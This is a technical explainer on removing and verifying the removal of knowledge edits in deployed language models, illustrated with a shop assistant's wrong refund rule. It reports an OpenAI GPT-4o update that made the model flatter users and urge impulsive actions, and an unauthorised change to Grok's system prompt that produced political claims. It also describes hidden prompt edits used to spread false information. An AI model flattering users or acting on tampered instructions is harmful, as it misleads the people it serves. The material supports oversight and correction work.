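Like any snapshot restore, going back to version 416 also drops the good corrections made since. Because ChronoMem deletes the later versions, the staff would have to copy out numbers 418 to 1,000 first, restore version 416, and then put back all of them except number 430. For a plain list of sentences, this is far more work than deleting two entries. Restoring makes more sense for an agent whose memory is full of summaries, because the summaries in version 416 predate the mistake and the staff would only have to regenerate the later ones. *Can Agents Forget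 When Asked?* (2026) tests whether an agent can forget one thing and keep the rest when a user asks in ordinary words. The deleted information often remained retrievable, so the staff can't yet leave the deletion to the agent.

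## Checking that a removed edit has no remaining effect

The staff have deleted edits 417 and 430. They ask the assistant how long customers have to request a refund, and it answers "14 days", as the base model does. This is a good sign, but after a clean deletion the edits must not affect the answer to any question. The staff can't ask every question, so they have to decide which ones to ask and what to compare the system with.

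### Which system to compare with

The right reference is a system with the same history, minus edits 417 and 430. The shop always has the base model, but can use it as the reference only for questions that no other edit affects. For example, edit 203 is still in force, so the assistant should tell customers they have 45 days to exchange an item. The base model wouldn't say this, so the assistant's correct answer would look like a fault if the shop compared the two.

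Comparing the other 998 edits with the store as it stood just before the deletion misses any damage that an edit did while it was in force. For example, the exchange entry's radius has been 0.4 instead of 0.5 ever since edit 417, so the comparison would find nothing wrong. Jiang and colleagues use the edited model as a reference in this way to judge the edits they want to keep.

The shop can get a proper reference from three sources:

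| Source | When it is enough |
|---|---|
| Replay of the log without 417 and 430 | Whenever the log is complete |
| Snapshot from just before 417 | If there were no later edits to keep; otherwise the staff must replay those on top |
| Base model with an empty store | If the store held no other edits |

If the staff deleted the edit by replay, they should build the reference in a separate run, because comparing the store with itself would show no difference even if the edit still had an effect.

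The reference also shows which apparent traces of an edit to ignore. Yao and colleagues put each of their test questions to an agent that had never seen the deleted item. They dropped one check, which used a language model as a judge, because it reported leaks in 34 per cent of cases where there was nothing to leak. In *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a model retrained without the news article that gave a Polish bus route's new number, 669, still produced "669" in the worst of 64 sampled answers. Sixty days is a plausible refund period, so the base model may sometimes suggest it without the edit. That answer is evidence of a residual effect only if it comes up more often than in the reference.

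### Five groups of questions

Each group of questions can reveal a different fault. Here, an answer fails if it differs from the reference, even if it is correct.

| Group | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | How long do I have to ask for a refund? | The entry still fires, or the system saved an old answer |
| Rephrasings | When is the latest I can get my money back? | A missed key or a reworded copy |
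| Facts that follow from the edit | I bought this 50 days ago. Can I still return it for a refund? | A summary or conclusion based on the edit |
| Near neighbours outside its scope | How long does a refund take to reach my bank? | A radius that is too wide or too narrow, or a damaged search index |
| Edits that should remain | How long do I have to exchange an item? | The deletion removed or weakened another correction |

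An edit that seems to be gone when a prompt is worded one way may still show when the same fact is prompted in other words. Jiang and colleagues tuned their reversal method on rephrased prompts, then tested it on the prompts used to make the edits. For Mistral-7B and one set of facts, the average distance from the original model, on a measure explained below, was 0.10 with the rephrased prompts and 1.42 with the editing prompts.

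Facts that follow from an edit are easy to overlook because the question that reveals them may not resemble the original prompt. In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first changed a model's answer about Marie's husband to Jacques, then changed Jacques's wife to Maurice. The model might still answer "Marie" when asked whose husband Jacques was. They tested many such pairs on GPT2-XL with ROME, a method that edits weights. The outdated answer became 97 per cent less likely when the second edit used the same wording as the first, but no less likely when the second edit stated the relationship in reverse.

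An edit can also affect a decision without appearing in the answer. Yao and colleagues gave an agent a user's preference against one of two similar service providers, then withdrew the preference and deleted it from memory. The agent never mentioned the preference but still avoided that provider every time, compared with 32 per cent of the time for an agent that had never received the preference. If the shop's assistant can approve refunds, the staff should test what it approves as well as what it tells customers.

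For near neighbours, *CounterFact*, a test set introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), uses similar subjects that share the edited subject's original answer. If an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, for example, a neighbour would be another building in Paris. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, made these questions harder by putting a statement of the edit in front of each one. They measured how often a model called GPT-J rated the correct answer above the edited one:

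| | Plain question | Question after a statement of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83% | 63% |
| Model edited with ROME | 79% | 33% |

The edit looked almost harmless when tested with the plain questions. Adding the statement revealed a much larger effect, but it also confused the unedited model, so comparing the two models is the only way to tell how much of the drop came from the edit. The shop's staff should likewise ask some neighbour questions midway through a conversation about refunds, since the earlier words can affect which entry activates.

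### Measuring the difference

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of questions for which the two systems give the same top answer. For n questions, it is

A = (1/n) × Σ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)

Here ŷᵢ is the answer to question i after the deletion, yᵢ is the reference's answer, and 1(...) equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used this formula to compare a repaired model with both the original and the edited one. With a Llama 3 model, the strongest setting left the edited answer in place for 6 per cent of facts but recovered the original answer for only 80 per cent. For the other 14 per cent, the repaired model gave neither answer. The shop would miss such cases if it only checked that "60 days" was gone.

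Agreement takes no account of how likely the other answers are. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

P(w) is the probability that the reference gives to answer w, and Q(w) is the probability after the deletion. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the shop keeps its corrections as text and the staff have missed a summary that contains "60 days":

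| Answer | Reference, P | After deletion, Q | P × ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.443 |
| 30 days | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.038 |
| 60 days | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.060 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.421 |

The top answer is "14 days" in both systems, so agreement is perfect. But if the assistant samples its answers from these probabilities, it will tell 40 per cent of customers "60 days", compared with 2 per cent for the reference. A customer who asks five times has a 92 per cent chance of getting "60 days" at least once. The difference shows up in the KL divergence, which is 0.42.

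Jiang and colleagues tried to reverse 50 zsRE edits in GPT2-XL, either by removing every edit or by editing only the chosen facts back. Both methods gave 99 per cent agreement with the original model on those facts, but the average KL divergence was 0.006 when every edit was removed and 0.194 when the facts were edited back. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) tested a model trained to forget Harry Potter. The model seemed to have forgotten when judged by its top answers, but for 38 per cent of questions the upper bound on its expected leakage was above 10 per cent.

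KL divergence can be small even when the probability of a rare but important answer differs a lot. Suppose the only possible answers are "14 days" and "60 days". If the reference gives "60 days" once in 1,000 answers and the assistant gives it once in 50, the divergence is only 0.016. The staff should therefore also compare the probability of "60 days" directly.

Models give probabilities for the next token, so researchers usually apply both measures to the first token of the answer. This is a reasonable shortcut for "14" and "60" but not for longer answers. When Jiang and colleagues made edited models start with the original model's first token, only 37 to 57 per cent of the following tokens agreed, depending on the model and editing method. The staff should also compare complete answers. If their provider doesn't supply probabilities, they can ask each question many times and count the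 answers.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose the deletion has left a fault that affects a share p of some kind of question. The chance that n independent questions of that kind all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with n passes, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

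The approximation works well except when n is very small. The exact figures are:

| Questions, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Luo and colleagues report four successful deletions for SoLA, but a method that fails half the time could produce the same result. Yao and colleagues found no leaks in 30 sessions of each kind after replay, which is better evidence but is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent.

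The questions also have to be independent. Asking one question 300 times gives a good estimate for that question and almost no information about others. When Yao and colleagues gave their replayed agent and the reference the same random numbers, all 450 pairs of answers matched exactly. But the pairs appear to come from about 90 sessions, with five from each, so for predicting a new session, the sample size is closer to 90 than 450.

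The bound applies only to the kind of question sampled. Three hundred successful tests on refund questions give no evidence about exchanges, where a split in GRACE can leave damage. Even 300 exchange questions may not be enough. If one exchange question in 2,000 falls in the band that the smaller radius no longer covers, a random sample of 300 will miss the band 86 per cent of the time. A shop that receives 10,000 exchange questions a month would still answer about five of them differently.

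When answers vary at random, a statistical test that finds no significant difference isn't enough for the staff to accept the deletion. Yao and colleagues warn that such a result doesn't prove the systems equivalent, since a small or noisy test can miss a real difference. Their test did detect a difference when they ran it on a cruder removal method, so it had at least some power. The shop can check its own test by running it on a copy that still contains edit 417. If that copy also passes, the test can't show that the edit is gone.

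### Comparing the stores directly

If edits are stored in a codebook, the staff can compare it with the reference codebook, which is more thorough than testing a sample of questions. A GRACE layer's output depends only on its input and its stored keys, values and radii. If the stored keys, values and radii all match the reference, and the base model and settings are the same, the two systems will behave identically on every question, including untested ones.

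Suppose the staff simply deleted row 88, and the log shows that no other edit affected the exchange entry:

| Row 61, exchange period | After deletion | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Same | Same |
| Value | Same | Same |
| Radius | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The comparison immediately reveals the fault, which a test of 300 random questions would probably miss. It also narrows the search for the fault's effects to questions at distances between 0.4 and 0.5 from the exchange key. Some differences may be harmless. For instance, if every point in that band is closer to another key than to the exchange key, the exchange entry wouldn't have fired there anyway.

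Hartvigsen and colleagues train new values from random numbers. If the replay reuses the logged values instead, every step has only one correct result, and the staff can require an exact match. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) similarly proves that if a machine-learning model's training involves no randomness, any method that meets the paper's standard for forgetting must meet it perfectly.

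The staff can check separate adapters the same way, by comparing the keys and the adapter files. For a text store, they can compare the sentences and summaries, but two graph indexes built from the same entries may have different links, so they also need to compare search results. A retrained side memory is harder to check because its numbers can differ throughout for reasons unrelated to the edit. Behavioural tests are then the main evidence, but *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) warns that tests of a model's output can overstate how much it has forgotten. It recommends also comparing the model's internal activations with those of a retrained model.

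Even if the stores match, the removed edit may persist outside them, for example in saved answers or open conversations, so the staff still need to query the live system.

### A test for edit 417

If the shop uses a GRACE codebook, the staff could proceed as follows:

1. Copy the current store and build a reference from the log without edits 417 and 430, using the same base model and the logged values. Leave any new "30 days" correction out of both, because it could answer the refund questions and hide what remains of the old edits.
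2. Compare the two stores. They pass if every key, value and radius matches. If anything is missing, added or different, replace the store with a correct replay and start again.
3. Put edits 417 and 430 back into a separate copy and ask the original refund question. The test is working only if this copy's answer differs from the reference's.
4. Ask both systems the original prompts of 417 and 430, all 998 remaining prompts, and 300 independently written questions from each of the other three groups. Always take the most probable answer. The deletion passes if every pair of answers matches, which bounds the failure rate near 1 per cent for each group of 300. One confirmed mismatch is a failure.
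5. Compare the next-token probabilities for the same questions. Run the reference twice to see how much they vary through rounding alone. The deletion fails if the KL divergence or the probability of "60" exceeds the reference's by more than that variation.
6. Ask the refund questions through the shop's website in a new conversation, with the "30 days" correction now in place. "60 days" is a failure even if the stores match, and the staff should look for a saved answer or another copy outside the codebook. "14 days" means that the new correction isn't firing.

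## Undoing edits written into the weights or hidden in a prompt

Suppose the shop had run its own copy of the model and written its 1,000 corrections into the weights. Correction 417 would have no entry to delete, so the staff would have to change the weights again to remove it. How cleanly they could do this would depend mostly on what they had saved.

### Subtracting a saved change

ROME changes one matrix in one layer of the model:

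W′ = W + u vᵀ

The edit changes the original matrix W into W′ = W + uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. For an input k, this adds u(vᵀk) to the layer's output, so v determines how strongly each input triggers the change and u determines what the change is. The matrix uvᵀ is called rank-one because all its rows are multiples of v.

If the staff saved u and v, they can subtract u vᵀ to get W back, apart from rounding in the last digits. Storing u and v also takes little space. In GPT2-XL, the matrix has 1,600 × 6,400 numbers, or about 10 million, while u and v together have 8,000, so the saved changes for 1,000 edits would take up less space than one copy of the matrix.

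### When two edits overlap

Subtraction removes an edit exactly if it is the only one or the most recent. Earlier edits are harder to remove, for the same reason as in adapters shared by several edits. Suppose the layer has only two weights, both zero at first. The layer multiplies each weight by the matching number in the key and adds the results to get the output. Edit 1 should make the key (1, 0) give an output of 1, and edit 2 should do the same for the key (0.6, 0.8). Each edit makes the smallest change to the weights that achieves this.

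Edit 1 changes the weights by (1, 0). The second key now gives 0.6, so edit 2 has to add only 0.4. It changes the weights by 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (0.24, 0.32).

| State | Weights | Output for key 1 | Output for key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After edit 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| After both edits | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.24 | 1 |
| After subtracting edit 1 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.24 | 0.4 |
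| Edit 2 alone | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |

Subtracting edit 1 leaves the second key at 0.4 instead of 1, and the first key at 0.24. The first key gave 0 in the original model, but its clean result is 0.6, as the last row shows.

The problem is that the keys overlap. If edit 2's key had been (0, 1), edit 1 would not have affected it, and subtraction would have been exact. ROME's rule also accounts for which inputs are common in ordinary text, but edits with similar keys still interfere in the same way.

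With a full log, the staff can still remove edits cleanly. In the example, they would subtract both changes, which returns the weights to zero, and then redo edit 2. To remove numbers 417 and 430, they would have to subtract the last 584 changes and redo 582 of the edits. It would be simpler to load a snapshot of the matrix from just before number 417 and redo those edits from there, which also avoids a build-up of rounding errors.

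### Recomputing a batch without one edit

MEMIT, a related method, writes many edits at once. In each layer that it edits, it calculates a single change from the whole batch:

Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

K and R each have one column per edit. The column in K contains the edit's key, and the column in R contains the difference between the output the edit requires and the current output. C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits the effect of the change on other knowledge.

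To remove one edit, the staff subtract Δ, delete that edit's column from K and R, and solve the equation again. In the two-key example, ignoring C, the smallest change that satisfies both edits gives the weights (1, 0.5), which produce an output of 1 for each key. Solving again without edit 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), the same weights as if edit 2 had been the only edit.

When MEMIT edits several layers, the saved keys are exact only for the first edited layer. MEMIT works upwards from the lowest layer it edits, and changing one layer alters the activations that reach the next. The staff have to run the prompts through the model again to get the keys for the other layers. They also have to redo any later batches, since MEMIT calculated those on top of this one.

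### Reversing an edit with another edit

If the staff know what correction 417 was but did not save its effect on the weights, they could make a second edit that changes "60 days" back to "14 days". Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) tested this approach on facts from CounterFact in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*. They edited a fact, edited it back, and reset the model before the next test. With MEMIT, they did this for batches of facts.

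They counted an answer as restored if the model gave it a higher probability than the edited answer. For neighbouring facts, which the edit should not affect, they checked whether the model still preferred the correct answer.

| Method and model | Restored, edited prompt | Restored, rephrasings | Neighbours correct after edit | Neighbours correct after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 99.9% | 96.1% | 75.6% | 78.4% |
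| ROME, GPT-J | 99.9% | 97.9% | 79.0% | 83.9% |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 98.9% | 96.2% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.7% | 98.3% | 81.3% | 83.5% |

In most cases, a reverse edit therefore restored the original answer. But Caddeo and colleagues found small, systematic differences in other behaviour and concluded that a reverse edit doesn't completely undo the first edit.

ROME also damaged the model severely in four of 1,000 cases, while MEMIT caused no such damage. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, hardly changed after a typical ROME edit but rose above 1,000 in these four cases. Editing the fact back didn't repair the model. For a false claim about the location of a place called Arthur, average perplexity was about 28,000 after the edit and 18 million after the reversal.

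The same four facts caused the collapses in both models. Two were about twin cities and two were about where places are located. Caddeo and colleagues suggest that changes to such facts spread easily to related ones. Another possible cause is that all four prompts begin with a one-word subject, since a model's activations for the first word of a text are often unusual. Whatever the cause, restoring a saved copy of the matrix would have undone the damage completely.

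The results for a third method, which trains one layer further on the new fact, show that the scores can mislead. GPT-J preferred the correct answer for only 10 per cent of neighbouring facts after the edit, but for 99 per cent after the reversal, far more than in any test of ROME or MEMIT. The high score may not mean the model recovered, because CounterFact's neighbours share the edited fact's original answer. If the first edit made the model say that almost everyone's mother tongue was English, the second may have made it say that almost everyone's was French, which is right for the neighbours of a French speaker. Perplexity supports this explanation. It was typically 2 per cent above the original after the edit and 8 per cent above after the reversal, so the model had moved further from its original state.

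### Finding an edit without a record

A company that downloads a model may not know whether somebody has edited it. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef and colleagues tried to recover the answer an edit had introduced from the edited weights alone. They made 600 ROME edits, each in a separate copy of the matrix, and put the copies into the model one at a time. Using the same meaningless input each time, they trained the other weights in the layer until the model produced the edited answer.

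The method identified the answer introduced by the edit for 99 per cent of new edits to GPT2-XL, 96 per cent for Llama 3 and 91 per cent for Qwen2.5. It did nearly as well on types of fact missing from its training examples. For the shop, it could reveal that an edit had introduced "60 days", but not which question that answered. Youssef and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify which of 30 types of fact had been edited. It was right 65 per cent of the time for GPT2-XL and 27 per cent for Llama 3.

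These tests had only one edit in each model, and making the training examples seems to require a clean copy of the matrix to edit. The method also identified fewer than 3 per cent of the new answers inserted by AlphaEdit, an editing method that restricts each change to directions with little effect on other knowledge.

### Removing the strongest parts of a matrix

Youssef and colleagues also tried to reverse edits without knowing what they were. They used singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, from strongest to weakest:

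W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each σ is the strength of its piece. A ROME edit is also a rank-one matrix, and it's usually strong enough to appear among the first few pieces. The researchers therefore dropped the strongest pieces and kept the rest. These are the best results for each model:

| Model | Pieces dropped | Original answer returned | Edited answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
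| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The method works best on GPT2-XL because its strongest piece is almost the same as the edit, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. In Llama 3, the similarity is only 0.20 and the edit is spread over several pieces. The researchers could find the best number of pieces to drop by comparing the results with the original answers, but someone without the original model would have to guess that number.

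Edits made with other methods were harder to reverse. For AlphaEdit, the best result on Llama 3 required dropping 2,162 pieces and restored 64 per cent of the original answers. After a batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits, the best results restored between 47 and 67 per cent, depending on the model.

Dropping pieces can also show that somebody has edited a matrix. Youssef and colleagues had GPT-J continue 100 ordinary passages while they dropped between 0 and 15 pieces. Each passage had an average of 1.4 different continuations with the original matrix and 2.5 with an edited one. Such a difference could warn the company that downloaded the model, though it wouldn't reveal what the edit was.

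### Reversing only the chosen edits

To spare the other edits, Jiang and colleagues keep the strongest pieces but weaken selected parts of them:

1. They separate the strongest pieces from the rest of the matrix, which they leave unchanged.
2. They give every number in each piece's u and v a gate between 0 and 1. A gate near 1 keeps the number and a gate near 0 almost removes it. They then rescale u and v to their original lengths, so that closing some gates doesn't weaken the whole piece.
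3. They build a rough substitute for the original model by dropping all the strongest pieces.
4. They train the gates until the chosen facts get nearly the same output as in the substitute. A penalty discourages changes at any word other than the last word of the fact's subject.

The method requires a list of the facts to reverse but not of the edits to keep. Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits to each model, then reversed either 50 of them together or one at a time. For comparison, they used AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back towards the substitute's answers. The figures for reversing 50 ROME edits measure agreement with the original model on the reversed facts and with the edited model on the rest.

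| Model and facts | Reversed, gates | Reversed, re-editing | Remaining, gates | Remaining, re-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 96% | 85% | 74% | 85% |
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 76% | 76% | 84% | 91% |
| GPT2-XL, zsRE | 97% | 99% | 77% | 47% |
| Llama 3, zsRE | 73% | 61% | 87% | 86% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves the remaining edits better and more consistently. The zsRE results for GPT2-XL strongly support this, but on CounterFact the simpler method kept more of the remaining edits in both models. In every row, both methods changed at least 9 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same.

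Reversing one edit at a time did less damage. On zsRE edits made to GPT2-XL with AlphaEdit, the gates preserved 95 per cent of the remaining answers when reversing a single edit, compared with 77 per cent when reversing 50 together. But if removing one correction made the shop lose 5 per cent of the others, about 50 customer questions would get a different answer.

### The University of Maryland's "undo button"

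In May 2026 the University of Maryland announced an "undo button" for AI memory, which Brachfeld (2026) describes in *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory* as a way to remove information from a model without damaging the rest. The research behind it, *Revisiting the Past* by Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), deals with documents a model learned from in training rather than with individual edits.

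The method, Model State Arithmetic, estimates a change that nobody recorded and then subtracts it. Developers usually save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights at different stages of training. Rezaei and colleagues take a checkpoint from before the model read the unwanted documents and train it briefly on those documents alone. If θ₀ is the checkpoint's weights and θ₁ is its weights after this training, the corrected model is

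θ(new) = θ(final) − α(θ₁ − θ₀)

The number α determines how much of the estimated change to subtract. If the researchers also have examples of knowledge to keep, they can calculate a second change from those and add it.

The test closest to the shop's problem used documents containing false information about well-known subjects. A Llama model with eight billion parameters answered 64.8 per cent of questions about these subjects correctly before training on the documents and 44.3 per cent afterwards. Model State Arithmetic brought accuracy back to 64.0 per cent, while the best of the other methods reached 49.2 per cent.

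Results were weaker on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 fictional authors. The researchers trained OLMo, a seven-billion-parameter model, on all the authors and then tried to remove 20 of them. According to a language model used as a judge, the corrected model no longer gave the true answer to 84 per cent of questions about the removed authors. But only 42 per cent of its answers were closest to those of a model not trained on those authors, so a large share of its answers matched neither the old answer nor that model's. Its score on the other 180 authors fell from 94 to 82 per cent.

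A competing method, RMU, removed more of the true answers (92 per cent) but matched the clean model on only 8 per cent, because the model it produced often refused to answer. Rezaei and colleagues point out that a refusal may reveal that somebody has removed something.

Brachfeld reports that the method still works with checkpoints from very early in training. This holds for the false-information test, where OLMo scored 45.7 per cent with a checkpoint from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier and 47.8 per cent with the closest one. On the fictional authors, however, the early checkpoint reduced the score for authors the model should have remembered to 64 per cent, so "without damage" is too strong a description.

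The method needs a suitable checkpoint and the documents to remove. It is most useful when a company can't afford to repeat the training that came after those documents. The shop wouldn't need it, because it can redo its edits from a snapshot.

### Edits hidden in a prompt

An edit can also be in a prompt the user never sees. A service might add "Customers have 60 days to ask for a refund" to every question before passing it to the model. The service's owner can delete the sentence, but a user sees only the answer. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied how to detect and reverse such edits when somebody has added them to spread false information.

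IKE edits a model's answer by putting a new fact and worked examples before the question. Such edits tend to make the model more certain of its answer, so a simple classifier can often detect them from the ten highest probabilities for the next token, which some commercial services provide. For Llama 3.1, the classifier caught 86 per cent of edited prompts, and 80 per cent of the prompts it flagged contained an edit.

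However, half of the test prompts contained edits, and edits would be rare in normal use. If one prompt in 100 contained an edit, then at the same error rates, about 4 per cent of the flagged prompts would actually contain one. The unedited prompts were also bare questions, averaging eight tokens for GPT2-XL, while the edited ones averaged 877. The classifier may therefore be detecting long prompts full of examples, whether or not they contain anything false. It might flag the shop's correct "30 days" entry just as readily as a false one.

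To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues put one or more extra tokens, which don't correspond to any word, between the hidden text and the user's question. They trained these tokens so that the model would answer as if the hidden text weren't there, without changing its answers to ordinary prompts. On average, this restored the original next token in 67 per cent of cases for GPT2-XL, 81 per cent for GPT-J and 84 per cent for Llama 3.1. Without the extra tokens, the edited and original outputs matched in about 2 per cent of cases or fewer.

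The extra tokens also changed 9 to 16 per cent of answers to prompts that contained no edit. Youssef and colleagues suggest using them only when the classifier flags a possible edit. A more basic problem is that the tokens make the model ignore everything before them, so in the shop's assistant they would also cancel the good corrections and the general instructions.

Adding these tokens requires access to the inside of the model, which most users don't have. Those who do can often read the prompt and remove the sentence directly. The researchers therefore looked for ordinary tokens with the same effect. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, the marker that normally begins a new text often worked, but in Llama 3.1 no ordinary token restored even 1 per cent of the answers.

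### Moving knowledge out of the weights

Another approach is to take knowledge out of the weights before anyone needs to delete it. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Externalization*, do this with models that handle both images and text. They train the model to forget a chosen concept and store the knowledge in a separate memory token. The model can then use that knowledge only when someone supplies the token. Users can also edit or combine the tokens.

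This makes removal reversible, but moving a concept out still involves changing the weights. If that change leaves some of the knowledge behind, taking away the token won't remove it.

A model can avoid the need to undo such edits by keeping facts in a database from the start. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) trains a small model to look facts up instead of memorising them. On the unlearning benchmark TOFU, deleting the relevant database entries made the model forget the chosen authors with no loss of general ability. NPO, which trains a model to forget, also damaged related knowledge that the model should have kept.

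*Co-LMLM* (2026) develops the same idea and reports a similar result. It also reports that blocking the model's access to its database substantially reduced its factual accuracy, so most of the knowledge was outside the weights. In both cases, the only evidence for forgetting is a statistical test that found no significant difference from a model without the deleted facts. The approach also requires training a new model on specially prepared text, so it can't help the shop with the model it already has.

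### External stores and weight edits compared

The table compares the two approaches for someone who still has access to the system. A log here includes the prompts, the targets and either the saved changes or a snapshot to start from. Side memories such as WISE fall between the two approaches.

| Task | External store with a log | External store without a log | Weight edits with a log | Weight edits without a log |
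|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the edits | Read the log | Read the entries in a text store; test prompts on a codebook or adapters | Read the log | Look for signs of editing; a single edit's answer may be recoverable |
| Trace an answer | See which entry fires, disable it and rerun; use the log if several edits share it | Do the same, but a shared entry won't show which edit was responsible | Rebuild the weights without each suspected edit and rerun | Infer the edited answer from the weights, which works for ROME but not AlphaEdit |
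| Remove one edit | Delete an independent entry, or replay the log | Delete the entry; changed radii, shared entries or summaries may remain | Subtract the latest edit; for an earlier one, replay or recompute the batch | Use gates or re-editing, which may change other edits |
| Remove every edit | Empty the store | Empty the store | Restore the original weights | Download the original model if it is available; otherwise drop the strongest pieces, with partial success |

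## What this control is worth when a deployed model must be corrected

The customer with the 50-day-old receipt is still waiting for a reply, and other customers have probably received the same wrong answer. The shop's staff have to stop the assistant from giving that answer, find the customers who received it, and replace the wrong rule with the right one.

### Responding to edit 417

| Step | External store with a log | Weight edit |
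|---|---|---|
| 1. Disable the edit | Switch off row 88 | Load different weights, or add an instruction to the prompt |
| 2. Find the affected answers | Search the query log for row 88 | Search for "60 days", then rerun the questions with and without the edit |
| 3. Remove the edit | Replay the log without 417 and 430 | Restore a snapshot and redo 582 later edits |
| 4. Test the result | Compare the store with a reference, then ask test questions | Ask test questions, including the prompts of all the other edits |
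| 5. Replace the edit | Add an entry for "30 days" | Make another weight edit and test the others again |
| 6. Tell those affected | Contact the customers found in step 2 | Do the same, with a less certain list |

The staff should copy the store before disabling row 88, because they may need it to trace other disputed answers. Disabling the row takes effect with the next question, but it brings back the base model's "14 days", which is also wrong and could make customers give up on refunds they are entitled to. Until the new correction is ready, the assistant should pass refund questions to a person. If the edit were in the weights, the fastest stopgap would probably be an instruction in the prompt, which is an external edit.

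The two approaches differ most at the second step. If the query log records each question, its answer, the entry that fired, and the nearest few entries with their distances, one search for row 88 lists every answer that entry could have changed. A weight edit has no entry to record, so the log can contain only questions and answers. A search for "60 days" would also find the correct answers about faulty items, and would miss a reply that said "two months". To tell which answers came from the edit, the staff would have to run each question through the model with and without it.

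Even the search for row 88 misses some customers. Edit 417 cut the exchange entry's radius from 0.5 to 0.4, so some people who asked about exchanges got the base model's answer instead of "45 days" without row 88 firing. The staff can find them by searching the recorded distances for questions between 0.4 and 0.5 from the exchange key.

Adding the right rule can bring this problem back. If the staff store "30 days" under the same prompt as edit 417, the new entry gets the same key, which is 0.8 from the exchange key. The answers differ, so GRACE splits the distance again and the exchange entry's radius returns to 0.4. This time a correct edit causes the problem, so removing it is not a solution. The staff should test exchange questions again after adding the new rule, and store "45 days" for any wording that now fails.

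When the staff contact customers, the date of purchase matters more than the date of the question. Someone who bought an item three weeks ago can still return it within the real 30-day limit if the shop writes today. If a customer waited until day 50, staff can use the log to confirm what the assistant told them, but managers and perhaps lawyers have to decide whether to honour the wrong answer.

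### Two corrections at AI companies

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, described the change as unauthorised. It directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got around the company's review process.

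Grok then raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this stopped within a few hours and that many of the replies were deleted. xAI said the next day that it had investigated, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed the change. The company didn't explain how it found the cause, who was responsible or the exact wording of the new text. It reported no loss of other instructions, but the deletions made it harder to establish what Grok had told people.

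Grok generated an explanation that blamed a rogue employee, and it gave one researcher what it presented as the altered text. Platformer warned readers not to trust this, since chatbots make things up. For the same reason, the shop's staff can't trace "60 days" by asking the assistant.

OpenAI's problem a few weeks earlier was in the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

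OpenAI had combined several changes in one update, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. In an early assessment, the company said the changes may have caused the problem together, partly by weakening the main signal that had kept flattery in check. It didn't report testing any of them separately to find the cause. Restoring the earlier model removed all the changes, including any that were harmless.

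The Grok change was an instruction about how to respond, and the GPT-4o update was a round of training with much wider effects than a new refund period, so neither was a factual edit. The difference in speed also has several causes. Anyone reading Grok's replies could see the fault, while OpenAI's behavioural tests had generally looked good and only some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI also rolled the update back slowly to keep the service stable.

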